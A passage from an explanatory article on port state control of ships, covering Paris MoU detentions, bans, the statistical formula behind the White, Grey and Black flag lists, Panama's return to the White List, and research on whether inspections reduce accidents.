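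Even an expanded inspection can miss problems. A Paris MoU instruction describes inspection as "a sampling process" that gives a snapshot of the ship on one day. Under the directive, an inspection report is not a certificate, so an owner can't use a clean one as proof that the ship meets the conventions.

Inspectors record each deficiency in a report for the captain, with the rule it breaks and what the ship must do about it. They recorded 51,797 deficiencies in the Paris region in 2025. About 17% concerned fire safety, and the most common individual deficiencies were failures in safety management and faulty fire doors. A ship can often sail with minor deficiencies and fix them later. If a deficiency is clearly hazardous to safety, health or the environment, the port must make sure the hazard is removed before the ship goes to sea, and it usually detains the ship until then.

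Inspectors use professional judgement to decide whether to detain a ship, and no fixed number of deficiencies leads to detention. About 9% of the deficiencies in 2025 were serious enough to justify detention. Detained ships had about seven of these serious deficiencies on average, so most detentions don't depend on a single borderline fault.

### Repair, release and appeal

Say the inspectors at Le Havre find that the tanker's fire pump doesn't work and that several fire doors won't close. They detain the ship and notify the authorities in Comoros and the society that issued its certificates. The owner has to arrange the repairs, and the inspectors come back to check them. If nobody in Le Havre can do the work, the French authority may let the tanker sail to the nearest suitable repair yard, on conditions that make the voyage safe.

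Ports make an exception for accidental damage. If a storm damaged a pump on the way in, the port doesn't issue a detention order as long as the captain reported the damage before arrival and the owner is having the pump properly repaired.

If a ship is obviously substandard in several areas, or all its main certificates are missing or invalid, inspectors can detain it and suspend the inspection until the owner has brought it up to standard. Otherwise the owner could use the inspectors as free surveyors and fix only the defects they happened to find.

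The owner can appeal, but the ship stays in port in the meantime. To get compensation for a delay, the owner has to prove that it was unjustified. For most owners, repairing the ship is probably quicker and cheaper than fighting the decision.

### The shared databases

The results go into THETIS, a database that the European Maritime Safety Agency runs in Lisbon for the whole Paris region. It combines them with records of ships' port calls, works out each ship's risk profile every day and lists the ships due for inspection. It also tracks each state's progress against its yearly commitment, so other members can see if it is falling behind.

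A risk score is reliable only if the records behind it are, and the directive tightens the rules for keeping those records. Authorities must pass on arrival and departure times within three hours. They also have 72 hours to validate an inspection report for publication. Where feasible, they do this by having an official who took no part in the inspection check the report.

Anyone can look up inspection results on the Paris MoU's website or on Equasis, a public database of ships' safety records. For a detained ship, the memorandum requires authorities to publish its company, flag and classification society, the reasons for the detention and how many days it lasted. If the ship carries bulk cargo, they also name the charterer that chose it. A cargo owner can therefore check a ship's history before hiring it, and risks being named in the record if it hires a bad ship.

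The Tokyo MoU calculates risk profiles for its region in its own database, APCIS. The Paris MoU profile uses only inspections made in the Paris MoU region, so if Chinese inspectors have detained a ship twice, those detentions add no points to its profile when it calls at Le Havre.

### What a detention costs

The owner's costs include the inspectors' fees, and the ship can't leave until the owner has paid them or given a guarantee. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency also charges for each return visit to check repairs.

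Lost income is likely to cost far more. If a tanker earns $30,000 a day, a five-day detention costs its owner $150,000 before any repairs. Wages, insurance and loan payments continue while the ship sits in port, and the owner may lose the next cargo if the ship arrives late. Detention therefore costs the owner of a busy ship in a strong market much more than the owner of an old ship with little work.

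A detention can also affect the rest of the fleet through the company's rating. Under the 2018 text, a company rates as low or very low if its detention rate over the past 36 months is more than two percentage points above the regional average, which is now about 4%. The memorandum sets no minimum number of inspections, so a single detention puts a company over the limit if its ships have had 16 inspections or fewer in that time. Every ship the company runs then gets two extra points.

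Suppose one of its other ships is a 15-year-old bulk carrier with a White List flag and a good classification society. That ship already has three points for its type and age, so the two company points make it high risk. Inspectors will now visit it about twice as often because of faults on a different ship. One detention would hardly affect a large operator with hundreds of inspections, so the rule is harder on small firms. But it gives owners a reason to look after the whole fleet, and they can't escape the points by changing one ship's flag.

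### Bans

A ship that is detained repeatedly can be banned from ports across the whole region, which the Paris MoU calls refusal of access. Under the 2018 text, a ship with a Black List flag faces a ban after three detentions in 36 months. A ship with a flag on the Grey List, which sits between the Black and White Lists, faces one after three detentions in 24 months. The new directive extends the 24-month rule to ships with White List flags or their successors, so they will no longer be exempt.

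| Step | What leads to it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| First ban | Three detentions within the set period | At least 3 months |
| Second ban | Too many detentions again | At least 12 months |
| Third ban | Any further detention | At least 24 months, and permanent if the ship then fails the conditions for return |
| Permanent ban | Any detention after the third ban | No end date |

A ban starts when the ship leaves port after repairs, so the port isn't left with a banned ship. Changing the flag or the owner doesn't lift the ban. To return after a third ban, the ship needs a White List flag, a recognised classification society and a company with a high rating. Few ships that have been banned three times are likely to have all of these. At the last step, the directive allows another 24-month ban instead of a permanent one for ships that have a top-rated flag and are certified by an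 EU-recognised society.

The ban doesn't lift automatically when the minimum period ends. Under the directive, the owner must apply to have it lifted and provide a statement from the flag state that the ship complies fully, based on a visit by a surveyor the flag state has authorised. The flag state must issue this statement itself, not through a recognised organisation. The ship then faces an expanded inspection on its next call. A port may still admit a banned ship in an emergency, for example to prevent pollution, if the owner has taken steps to make its entry safe.

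Authorities can also ban a ship that leaves port while detained, or that gets permission to sail to a repair yard and never arrives. From 2027 such a ban will last at least 12 months. Without these bans, an owner could promise to repair a ship elsewhere and then keep trading instead.

Paris members issued 45 bans between 2023 and 2025, with the annual number rising from 11 in 2023 to 19 in 2025. Repeated detentions led to 33 of them. Another 11 went to ships that failed to call at the agreed repair yard, and one to a ship that had left in breach of its detention. Bans were rare compared with the roughly 2,000 detentions in the same period. Panama's ships received the most bans of any flag, with seven in 5,731 inspections, while Cameroon's received six in 138.

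## How does a flag end up on the Black List?

The Paris MoU puts a flag on its Black List when inspectors detain the flag's ships in clearly more than 7% of inspections. It counts only inspections and detentions in its region over the last three calendar years. A state that ratifies conventions or hires more surveyors gets off the list only if inspectors then detain fewer of its ships.

Any flag can have a run of bad luck, so the MoU uses a formula that allows for chance.

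### The formula

The Paris MoU's *Explanatory note* (2026) sets two limits on the number of detentions:

Black limit = Np + 0.5 + z√(Np(1 − p))

White limit = Np − 0.5 − z√(Np(1 − p))

- N is the number of inspections of the flag's ships in the three years. Flags with fewer than 30 don't appear on any list.
- p is the detention rate that the MoU's committee has chosen as its yardstick, 7% (0.07). Np is therefore the number of detentions a flag would have at exactly that rate.
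- √(Np(1 − p)) is the standard deviation, which measures how far the number of detentions would typically stray from Np through luck alone.
- z is 1.645. It sets the margin so that a flag whose true rate was 7% would cross the black limit by chance only about one time in twenty.
- The 0.5 is a small correction, needed because detentions come in whole numbers and the statistical curve behind z is smooth.

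A flag with more detentions than the black limit goes on the Black List, and one with fewer than the white limit goes on the White List. Flags in between are Grey because their record is too close to 7%, or too short, to put them on either list.

Inspectors in the region inspected Panama's ships 5,731 times between 2023 and 2025. A detention rate of 7% would mean about 401 detentions. The standard deviation is 19.3, and multiplying it by 1.645 and rounding up for the correction gives a margin of about 32 on each side. The limits are about 433 and 369. Panama had 338 detentions, which is below the lower limit, so it is on the White List, although its rate of 5.9% is well above the regional average of about 4%.

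Panama's officials compared its 5.9% detention rate with a White List standard of 7%, according to The Maritime Executive's *Panama Ship Registry Returns to Paris MoU “White List”* (2026). The actual threshold for a flag with that many inspections is about 6.4%, and it is lower for flags with fewer inspections. Sierra Leone's rate was slightly lower than Panama's, at 5.8% (10 detentions in 172 inspections), but it is on the Grey List because its White List limit is 6 detentions.

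### What small samples do

Tunisia had 5 detentions in 31 inspections, a rate of 16%. Its black limit is 5.007 detentions, so it narrowly stays on the Grey List. Saint Kitts and Nevis has a lower rate, 11%, but is on the Black List because that rate comes from 372 inspections, which makes bad luck an unlikely explanation.

Small flags with good records can also miss the White List because they have too few inspections. Poland and Morocco each had 43 inspections. Poland had no detentions and is White, while Morocco had one and is Grey. Under the formula, a flag with one detention needs about 73 inspections to reach the White List. India had one detention in 45 inspections and is Grey, despite a detention rate of only 2.2%.

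### The excess factor

The Black List also ranks flags by how far they are over the limit. The MoU raises the yardstick by three percentage points at a time, recalculating the black limit each time, until the limit is higher than the flag's number of detentions. Each step adds one point to what it calls the excess factor. A flag exactly at the ordinary black limit has an excess factor of 1.

Cameroon had 44 detentions in 138 inspections, against a limit of 15.

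| Yardstick | Black limit for 138 inspections | Excess factor at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15.1 | 1 |
| 10% | 20.1 | 2 |
| 13% | 24.9 | 3 |
| 16% | 29.7 | 4 |
| 19% | 34.3 | 5 |
| 22% | 38.9 | 6 |
| 25% | 43.4 | 7 |
| 28% | 47.8 | 8 |

Cameroon's 44 detentions are 14% of the way from 43.4, the limit for an excess factor of 7, to 47.8, the limit for a factor of 8, so its excess factor is 7.14. Cameroon would be over the limit even if the MoU tolerated detentions in a quarter of inspections.

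An excess factor from 1 to 2 counts as medium risk, from 2 to 3 as medium to high, from 3 to 4 as high, and 4 or more as very high. Grey flags have factors between 0 and 1. For White flags, the MoU lowers the yardstick instead, so most of their factors are negative. Panama's is −0.19, which puts it 36th of the 40 White flags.

### The present lists

The current lists apply from 1 July 2026 to 6 July 2027, according to the Paris MoU's *White, Grey and Black List*. They name 40 White, 19 Grey and 10 Black flags. These are the ten:

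| Flag | Inspections 2023–2025 | Detentions | Rate | Excess factor | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saint Kitts and Nevis | 372 | 42 | 11.3% | 1.59 | Medium |
| Palau | 517 | 60 | 11.6% | 1.80 | Medium |
| Togo | 213 | 28 | 13.1% | 1.87 | Medium |
| Guinea-Bissau | 83 | 13 | 15.7% | 1.91 | Medium |
| Belize | 259 | 35 | 13.5% | 2.08 | Medium to high |
| Vanuatu | 339 | 48 | 14.2% | 2.40 | Medium to high |
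| Viet Nam | 44 | 9 | 20.5% | 2.48 | Medium to high |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | 4.99 | Very high |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 28.8% | 6.55 | Very high |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | 7.14 | Very high |

Together these flags account for about 5% of the region's inspections and 20% of its detentions. The Black List also had ten flags in 2014, when 43 were on the White List and 19 on the Grey List, according to Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Approves New Performance Lists* (2015).

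The Tokyo MOU now calls its categories low, medium and high performance, but its published limits fit the same formula with the same 7%. Its *Flag Performance List* for 2026–2027 has 15 low performers. Some flags do much worse in one region than in the other. Sierra Leone is on the Paris MOU's Grey List but is a low performer in the Tokyo region, where it had 163 detentions in 1,197 inspections. Vanuatu is on the Paris MOU's Black List but is rated medium in the Tokyo region.

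### Ratings of surveyors and companies

The Paris MoU rates recognised organisations with the same formula, but with a yardstick of 2% and steps of one percentage point, and counts only detentions for faults that inspectors blame on the organisation. An organisation needs at least 60 inspections in three years to be rated. Thirty-one had enough, according to IIMS's *Rising detention rates and recurring areas of concern*, a summary from a marine surveyors' institute. Eleven rate as high and 18 as medium. The other two, the Bulgarian Register of Shipping and the Hellas Naval Bureau of Shipping, rate as low. A catch-all entry for other organisations also rates as low, with 35 detentions in 342 inspections, compared with 26 in 18,350 for DNV.

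The Tokyo MOU also rates the companies that run ships. After a trial in 2025, it began publishing quarterly lists of high-performing and under-performing companies from 1 January 2026. InterManager, the ship managers' trade association, has published an account of an earlier EU list of the poorest-performing managers, which was based on Paris, Tokyo and US Coast Guard records and included some well-known companies. A company list can still affect an owner who responds to a bad flag rating by changing flags.

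### Why registries care

The flag lists affect everyone under a state's authority, including those who did nothing wrong, as do the lists of countries that regulators keep in finance and aviation. When a flag drops from White to Grey, none of its ships can count as low risk, and if it drops to the Black List, they also get extra risk points.

When a flag drops to the Grey List, the best owners lose most, because their ships had the lightest inspection schedule. They are also the customers a registry most wants to keep, and they can move their ships to another flag or press the registry to reform. The International Chamber of Shipping's *Shipping Industry Flag State Performance Table 2025/2026* (2026) advises owners to check whether a flag state "has sufficient substance before using it" and to press their flag administrations to improve.

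If the good owners leave and the registry doesn't reform, its detention rate rises because the remaining ships are worse on average. A registry that gets its income from owners with few other options may not mind. Cameroon, for instance, is so far over the limit that removing a few ships from its register wouldn't get it off the Black List.

### Panama's three years on the Grey List

Panama dropped from White to Grey in 2023, according to Kaikoumu's *The Paris MoU Committee approved at its 57th meeting the 2023 inspection results* (2024). Within a week, Panama's maritime authority promised to keep cleaning up the fleet and said it had removed 216 ships from the register, according to the news report *Panama pledges to purge more substandard ships from world's largest registry*.

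Panama later went further and stopped registering oil tankers and bulk carriers more than 15 years old, according to Offshore Energy's *Panama ends flag access for aging tankers and bulkers*. Its officials had found that 71% of the fleet's detentions between 2023 and mid-2025 involved bulk carriers, general cargo ships and oil tankers above that age. The age limit does not cover general cargo ships, although they have a higher detention rate in the Paris region than the other two types. Panama also began targeting its riskier ships for inspection before they reached Paris MoU ports, according to Baird Maritime's *Panama returns to Paris MOU White List*.

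Panama returned to the White List in July 2026. The Panama Ship Registry's *Panama Returns to the Paris MoU White List Through Stronger Maritime Governance* (2026) credits a sustained strategy, and the detention figures partly support this. They work out to detentions in about 7% of inspections of Panama's ships in 2023, 5.2% in 2024 and 5.4% in 2025. Most of the improvement came before the age limit, so the early removals are a more likely cause. Panama's return to the list came later than the improvement because the MoU counts three years at a time, and a registry has to wait for its bad years to drop out.

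Not all the removals were about safety. Panama struck off more than 650 ships between 2019 and mid-2025, partly to comply with US sanctions, according to Reuters' *Panama removes over 650 ships from registry amid sanctions, stricter rules* (2025). One decree requires the registry to start removing any ship if it or its owner is on certain international sanctions lists. The decree had led to 107 cancellations by April 2025, according to MarineLink's *Panama Establishes Zero-Tolerance Policy for Misuse of its Flag* (2025). A sanctioned tanker may be in good condition, so removing it doesn't necessarily lower the flag's detention rate. Removing a ship in poor condition improves the flag's record, but the ship still needs repair.

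Panama still had more ships on its register than any other flag when it left the Grey List, so the listing evidently didn't drive most owners away, though it did worry the registry.

Sierra Leone and Albania both rose from the Black List to the Grey List in the 2023 results, according to Seatrade Maritime's *Greece slides down Paris MoU white list rankings* (2024). Sierra Leone's registry now advertises how close it is to the White List. Four fewer detentions would have put it there, according to Ship Management International's *Sierra Leone Flag moves closer to Paris MoU White List*, and the formula confirms this. But because Sierra Leone's ships do so badly in Asia, its better record in Europe may partly reflect which of its ships trade there.

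The ratings also depend on honest inspectors. In 2026, detentions of Panama-flagged ships in China rose sharply during a dispute over two ports at the Panama Canal. The Maritime Executive reported that China denied retaliating and attributed the detentions to accidents with fishing boats. If a port state detained ships for political reasons, the formula would count those detentions like any others.

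### Is 7% too lenient?

The MoU describes flags above the black limit as "significantly worse than average", but the rate it compares them with is well above the regional average of about 4%. Four flags on the White List did worse than that average: Panama, Antigua and Barbuda, Liberia and, very slightly, Barbados.

If the MoU used 4% in the same formula, Panama's black limit would fall to 254 detentions. Panama had 338, so it would go straight from the White List to the Black List, as would Antigua and Barbuda. Liberia and Barbados would move to the Grey List. So the objection is right about the White List, which includes flags with mediocre records, but it is weaker against the Black List, where every flag has a detention rate above 11%.

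With a fixed yardstick, a registry knows what it has to achieve, and every flag could in principle reach the White List. But the 7% yardstick has become easy to meet. White flags now account for about 91% of inspections, so the label does little to separate good flags from average ones.

### Good ships under bad flags

Inspectors detain ships flying Black List flags in about one in six inspections, so most of these ships aren't bad enough to detain. Their owners might reasonably complain about extra inspections caused by other people's ships.

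But in 2025, inspectors found deficiencies in 93% of inspections of ships under the ten Black List flags, compared with 60% across the region. In the Tokyo region, more than 60% of under-performing ships flew blacklisted flags, according to Lloyd's List's *Pandemic may have made the fleet worse, says Tokyo MOU*. The flag is therefore a useful clue, but it can't make a ship high risk by itself.

The inspection system itself may cause some of the gap. Ships with bad flags are more likely to get the fullest inspections, which find more faults and help keep the flag on the list. The formula also counts inspections rather than ships, so a few very bad ships can badly hurt a flag's record. Five of Cameroon's ships received a first ban for repeated detentions between 2023 and 2025. At three detentions each, they may account for about a third of the flag's 44 detentions.

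Flags with very few visits have a better case that the lists are unfair. Kuwait's ships had no detentions in 26 inspections, but 26 is too few for the flag to be listed, so even a perfectly maintained Kuwaiti ship can't get the lightest inspection schedule. The International Chamber of Shipping warns owners not to judge a flag by its absence from a White List, because its ships may not call in that region.

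### The new method

On 6 July 2027 the Paris MoU will replace its formula with a comparison of detention rates against the overall average. *Information on new RO performance calculation* sets out the rules for recognised organisations and describes the change as consistent with the one for flags. A detention rate below the average will earn a high rating, a rate from the average up to just under twice the average will earn a medium rating, and anything higher will earn a low one.

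If the same thresholds applied to flags, the figures for 2023 to 2025 would give these results:

| Flag | Detention rate | Present list | Likely new rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 2.2% | Grey | High |
| Barbados | 4.1% | White | Medium |
| Liberia | 4.4% | White | Medium |
| Panama | 5.9% | White | Medium |
| Tunisia | 16.1% | Grey | Low, unless small flags get special treatment |
| Cameroon | 31.9% | Black | Low |

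This would affect Liberia and Panama most. Their ships account for almost a quarter of inspections in the region, and none of those ships could count as low risk because their flags would be rated medium. All ten Black List flags would receive a low rating.

The new method is stricter but makes no allowance for chance. Barbados had 39 detentions, and one fewer would have put it below the average. A flag whose own record stays the same can also lose its high rating when others improve.

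The MoU will use separate criteria for small organisations so that a single detention doesn't lead directly to a low rating. The European Parliament and Council also want flags with small fleets to be treated fairly, and have left it to the European Commission to adopt the detailed method for EU members.

Inspectors will link a serious fault to a certificate, and the fault will count against whichever recognised organisation issued or endorsed that certificate. They will no longer decide whether the organisation was to blame. Inspectors began recording the links between faults and certificates in January 2026, so the first ratings will use only one year of data, and a full three years won't be available until July 2029. The MoU will also list organisations alphabetically within each category, to stress that the ratings are only meant to help choose ships for inspection.

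The Tokyo MOU will adopt new calculations for flags and recognised organisations, harmonised with those in Paris, on 1 January 2028.

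## Does port state control make shipping safer?

Port state control probably prevents some serious accidents. But researchers have found it much easier to show that ships have fewer faults after an inspection than to show that they sink less often. Detention rates, which ports publish every year, can't show whether port state control makes shipping safer, because they depend not only on the condition of the ships but also on which ships inspectors choose and how strict the inspectors are.

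### Why the effect is hard to measure

Ports deliberately inspect the ships they expect to be worst, so a simple comparison of inspected and uninspected ships can make inspections seem to cause accidents even when they prevent them. Suppose risky ships have a 2% chance of a serious accident each year, other ships have a 0.5% chance, and an inspection halves a ship's risk. If ports inspect only the risky ships, those ships will still have accidents twice as often as the rest (1% against 0.5%).

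Serious accidents are also rare. If a fleet of 20,000 ships has 40 in a typical year, chance alone will often move the total by six or more in either direction. Inspections that prevented one in ten would lower the total by only four.

Comparing accidents before and after ports began inspecting ships doesn't help much in judging whether inspections made shipping safer, because other things changed over the same years. Double hulls replaced single hulls on tankers, insurers and charterers checked ships for themselves, and the age of the fleet changed as owners scrapped old ships and bought new ones.

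Mejia, Cariou and Wolff (2010), in *Vessels at risk and the effectiveness of Port State Control inspections*, credit port state control with a major part in the fall in accidents over the previous decade, but present this as the general view and don't test it. They point out that accident data are poor and that it is hard to link the cause of an accident to an earlier inspection. Identifying an accident that an inspector prevented by finding a fault is harder still. Much of the research therefore uses data on deficiencies and detentions, which are far more common than accidents.

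### What inspectors find the next time

In *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008) used 4,080 observations from the Swedish Maritime Administration for 1996 to 2001. In the 874 cases where they could compare a ship's inspection with its next one, the number of deficiencies fell by 63% on average.

That is a large improvement, but some of it would probably have happened anyway. A ship that does unusually badly at one inspection will tend to look better at the next, whatever its owner does. Owners also learn what inspectors look for and can fix those things first. If an owner stopped sending a bad ship to Sweden after an inspection, that ship would be missing from the 874 cases.

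Mejia and colleagues studied a larger set of records, from 42,071 inspections by Indian Ocean countries between 2002 and 2009. Of the ships with deficiencies at one inspection, more than 60% had fewer at the next and about 30% had more. But half of the bulk carriers with no deficiencies at one inspection had some at the next. The number of deficiencies on a ship evidently rises and falls between inspections through chance and ordinary wear as well as repairs.

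The same kinds of deficiency also tend to recur. A ship with a fire-safety or lifesaving deficiency at one inspection was about 17 percentage points more likely to have that kind of deficiency at the next inspection than a similar ship without one. The increase was about 16 points for structural deficiencies and 6 for certificate deficiencies, with no clear effect for safety-management deficiencies.

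Age mattered even more. Ships over 25 years old were 40 percentage points more likely to have structural deficiencies than ships under five. Mejia and colleagues suggest that faults on older ships cost more to correct, while paperwork is easier to fix. An owner who plans to scrap a ship in two years has little reason to replace its steel, so inspections may improve an old ship's paperwork more than its hull.

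### Do inspected ships have fewer accidents?

Knapp and Franses (2007), in *Econometric analysis on the effect of port state control inspections*, directly tested how inspections relate to later accidents. They used logistic regression, which estimates how different factors change the chance of an event. They could measure an effect on very serious casualties, the IMO category for accidents in which a ship is lost, someone dies or there is severe pollution. They could not measure an effect on less severe accidents.

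The effect appeared only for the worst accidents, which is a little surprising because there are fewest of them to study. Reporting may be part of the reason. Everyone notices when a ship sinks, but an owner may not report a minor engine failure, and patchy records would hide any effect. Regression also adjusts only for recorded differences between ships, such as age and type. An owner's attitude to maintenance affects both inspections and accidents, but no database records it.

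In *Estimated incident cost savings in shipping due to inspections*, Knapp, Bijwaard and Heij (2011) combined records of more than half a million ship arrivals with the insured values of hulls, cargoes and liabilities to estimate how much inspections save by preventing accidents. They estimated that a port state control inspection saves between $70,000 and $190,000 on average, with medians of $20,000 to $45,000. The averages are higher because a few inspections, probably of large and risky ships, account for much of the saving. An inspection usually takes one or two officers about a day, so even the median saving would probably be several times its cost.

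Knapp (2020) made a similar estimate for the whole world in *Quantification and analysis of risk exposure in the maritime industry*. The paper estimates that inspections avert incident costs equal to 25% to 40% of the total value at risk each year, and that the drop in inspections during the pandemic reduced the averted costs by 6% to 11% in 2020. Such estimates depend on a figure for how much an inspection lowers the risk of an accident, so any error in that figure carries through to the estimate of averted costs.

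Tokyo MOU members made 38% fewer inspections in 2020 than in 2019. But the pandemic also disrupted trade, crew changes and repair schedules, so it would be hard to attribute a change in accidents that year to the drop in inspections.

### Are ports inspecting the right ships?

Ports pay extra attention to ships with past detentions, assuming that these ships are also the most likely to have accidents. *Shipping inspections, detentions, and incidents* (Heij and Knapp, 2019) tested this by estimating a ship's chance of detention and its chance of a serious or very serious incident. The correlation between the two was very low.

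The correlation between ships' inspection records and their accidents may be weak because inspectors look for problems that cause few accidents. Human error and bad weather cause many accidents, and a ship with perfect fire doors can still run aground. But the correlation could also be weak because detention works. If owners have to repair bad ships, those ships will have fewer accidents than their records would suggest. We can't tell from the correlation alone which explanation is right.

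A ship's detention record is a poor guide to how dangerous it is, and Heij and Knapp found that ports could prevent more incidents by using accident records as well as detention records. Heij, Bijwaard and Knapp (2011) had reached much the same conclusion in *Ship inspection strategies*, using data on over 400,000 ship arrivals between 2002 and 2007. Those data predate the Paris MoU's 2011 targeting scheme, but that scheme still gives no points for past accidents.

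Knapp and Heij (2019), in *Improved strategies for the maritime industry to target vessels for inspection*, estimated how much better ports could get at choosing which ships to inspect. Their method missed 14% to 27% fewer risky ships than random selection did. This gain is useful but modest, and it suggests that serious accidents are hard to predict even with data on the whole world fleet.

### Why have detention rates risen?

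The Maritime Executive's *Preventable PSC Detentions are Increasing Across the Fleet* reported in 2026 that detentions had risen by about 70% in five years. The figure came from Survitec, which sells safety equipment to shipowners. Most of the detained ships in its data were detained only once, so ships detained repeatedly can't explain the increase.

However, five years earlier, during the pandemic, ports were making far fewer inspections than usual. The Paris and Tokyo groups together detained ships 1,943 times in 2025, up 28% from 1,519 in 2019, while their inspections rose by about 6%.

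Their annual figures show how much depends on the starting year. The deficiency columns give the average number of faults per inspection.

| Year | Paris detention rate | Paris deficiencies | Tokyo detention rate | Tokyo deficiencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.87% | 2.4 | 3.44% | 2.6 |
| 2017 | 3.89% | 2.3 | 3.00% | 2.4 |
| 2018 | 3.20% | 2.2 | 2.96% | 2.3 |
| 2019 | 2.99% | 2.2 | 3.13% | 2.3 |
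| 2020 | 2.94% | 2.2 | 2.54% | 1.8 |
| 2021 | 3.49% | 2.4 | 2.31% | 1.8 |
| 2022 | 4.27% | 2.8 | 2.91% | 1.9 |
| 2023 | 3.86% | 2.8 | 4.32% | 2.5 |
| 2024 | 4.03% | 3.0 | 3.71% | 2.4 |
| 2025 | 4.18% | 3.1 | 3.53% | 2.5 |

The Paris MoU describes its recent rates as significantly higher than before the pandemic. They are significantly higher than in 2018 and 2019, but the 2025 rate is only 0.3 percentage points above the 2016 and 2017 rates, and a difference that small could be due to chance. Tokyo's 2025 rate is lower than its 2015 rate of 3.67%.

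A rising detention rate could mean that ships are in worse condition, that ports have become better at choosing bad ships to inspect, or that inspectors now detain ships for faults they would once have let pass.

Ships detained in the Paris region had 5.6 serious deficiencies on average in 2019 and 6.9 in 2025. This is evidence that ships were in worse condition. If inspectors had only become more willing to detain ships, more detentions would rest on one or two borderline faults, and the average would have fallen. However, the average could also have risen because inspectors started to classify more faults as serious.

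Inspectors find more deficiencies of a particular kind when they look for them. In autumn 2025 the Paris and Tokyo MOUs ran a campaign on the systems that clean ships' ballast water, which can carry invasive species between oceans. Tokyo recorded three times as many ballast water deficiencies in 2025 as in 2024, and the Paris count rose from 965 to 1,591. Ballast systems can't have deteriorated that much in a year, so the increases must be at least partly due to closer inspection.

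The Tokyo MOU's figures for the pandemic years also suggest that deficiency counts depend partly on how thorough inspections are. Deficiencies per inspection fell by almost a quarter in 2020, when many crews were stuck on board and owners had trouble arranging repairs. Ships are unlikely to have improved in those conditions, so inspectors were probably less thorough, and part of the later rise probably reflects a return to normal inspections. The Tokyo MOU attributes the rise more to poor maintenance, because faults in hull structure, machinery and emergency systems have increased for several years running.

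The Paris MoU found no single kind of deficiency behind the increase in its detention rate, but the increase since 2023 came from bulk carriers. Their detention rate rose from 3.6% in 2023 to 5.4% in 2025, while the rate for general cargo ships fell slightly. If the bulk carrier rate had stayed at its 2023 level, the overall rate would have dropped to about 3.8%. This suggests a problem with bulk carriers, or a change in how ports choose and inspect them, rather than a general decline across shipping.

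Better evidence would separate these explanations. If targeting had improved, high-risk ships would make up more of the inspections, while the detention rate within each risk class would stay about the same. If inspectors had become stricter, detention rates would rise at some ports but not at others that the same ships visit. The best test would be to inspect a small random sample of ships every year against a fixed checklist. This would show whether the fleet was getting worse, because targeting would not affect which ships were inspected. Knapp and Heij include benchmark samples among the options for policymakers.

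Detention rates can also rise while shipping gets safer. In the Indian Ocean records that Mejia and colleagues studied, the rate rose from 5.6% in 2002 to 10.0% in 2008, in a decade when accidents were generally falling.

### The same rules, applied differently

Comparisons between regions are also hard to interpret. The Black Sea MoU's detention rate has reached 9.07%, more than twice the Paris MoU's rate, but different ships visit the two regions.

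Differences within one region are harder to excuse, because the members apply the same conventions and share guidelines. These are the 2025 figures for eight members of the Tokyo MOU:

| Member | Inspections | Share on high-risk ships | Share that found a deficiency | Detention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 528 | 88% | 88% | 8.5% |
| China | 9,894 | 49% | 95% | 7.0% |
| Australia | 2,769 | 24% | 62% | 4.8% |
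| Japan | 4,014 | 42% | 70% | 2.5% |
| Chile | 767 | 21% | 69% | 1.2% |
| Philippines | 1,941 | 43% | 75% | 0.5% |
| Peru | 1,554 | 20% | 5% | 0.4% |
| Viet Nam | 3,076 | 44% | 40% | 0.1% |

Singapore's high rate is easy to explain because it inspects few ships and almost all of them are high risk. The gap between China and Viet Nam is harder to explain. Nearly half the ships that each country inspected were high risk, yet Viet Nam ordered only three detentions in the year. At China's rate, it would have ordered about 214. Chile and Peru are neighbours with almost the same share of high-risk ships, but Chilean inspectors found deficiencies in 69% of inspections and Peruvian inspectors in 5%.

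Some of this may reflect real differences between ships, because the high-risk class covers both old coasters and large tankers. But it is hard to believe that ships are about fifteen times as likely to have a fault in Chile as in Peru.

Inspectors in different countries also focus on different kinds of deficiency. In the Indian Ocean data, a deficiency recorded in Australia was 9 percentage points more likely to concern fire safety or lifesaving equipment than one recorded in the region's smaller inspecting countries, after Mejia and colleagues allowed for the ship's age, type and flag. It was 7 points less likely to concern the ship's structure. They suggest the reason is that national authorities have different priorities.

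This unevenness makes the regional statistics less reliable. Without China, the Tokyo MOU's detention rate for 2025 would be 2.2% instead of 3.5%, so a change in Chinese policy could look like a change in the condition of ships across Asia. It also makes the flag lists less fair, because a flag whose ships mostly visit Chinese ports tends to score worse than one whose ships mostly visit Viet Nam.

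Bribery could explain some low detention rates, but so could a shortage of trained inspectors or a habit of letting ships sail with a list of repairs to make later. Inspection statistics can't distinguish between these. An inspector who takes money to overlook a broken pump files a clean report, and so does one who threatens to detain a ship unless the captain pays, if the captain does. Neither a low detention rate nor a high one shows whether inspectors take bribes.

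It would be more useful to look for ships that pass inspection in one port and are detained in the next a few days later. If this kept happening after inspections at the same port, or by the same inspector, the authorities would have good reason to investigate. Shared databases make this comparison possible. They also put a corrupt inspector at some risk, since a colleague in another country may soon board the same ship. The Tokyo and Indian Ocean groups covered the code of conduct for inspectors at a joint seminar in February 2025.

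### What inspections do for ships of lax flags

The clearest effect of port state control on these ships is that it gets faults repaired. Between 2023 and 2025, Paris MoU inspectors made 397 detentions of ships from the ten flags now on the Black List. In each case the ship had serious faults that its flag state had failed to prevent or correct, and the owner could not legally resume trading until they were repaired. A few owners broke this rule, but in most cases the port enforced standards that the flag state should have enforced. Inspections have no effect on ships that never call at these ports.

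It is less certain how many accidents this prevented. Cariou and colleagues found that a ship's flag helped predict its number of deficiencies, so inspectors have more to correct on ships under some flags than others. Knapp and colleagues found that inspections saved more money on older and larger ships, and on ships whose flag or classification society was listed as "undefined" in their data. This fits the idea that inspections do the most good where other checks are weakest, although an undefined flag isn't the same as a lax one.

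Ships flying other flags can be dangerous too. When Knapp compared the value at risk per ton of shipping, traditional flags had some of the highest figures. Their ships may simply be worth more, but a port that inspected only ships flying lax flags would miss much of the potential damage.

There is little sign that inspections have improved the worst registries. In the Paris region, the detention rate for ships flying Cameroon's flag rose from 26% in 2024 to 34% in 2025. Tanzania's rose from 25% to 28%, and that of Comoros stayed at about 24%. Belize's fell from 20% to 10%, though on only 92 inspections in 2025. Panama tightened its rules after it moved to the Grey List, but it had many good customers to lose. For registries like Cameroon's, ports seem to be getting individual ships repaired without changing how the registry behaves.

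## How do ships and states get round it?

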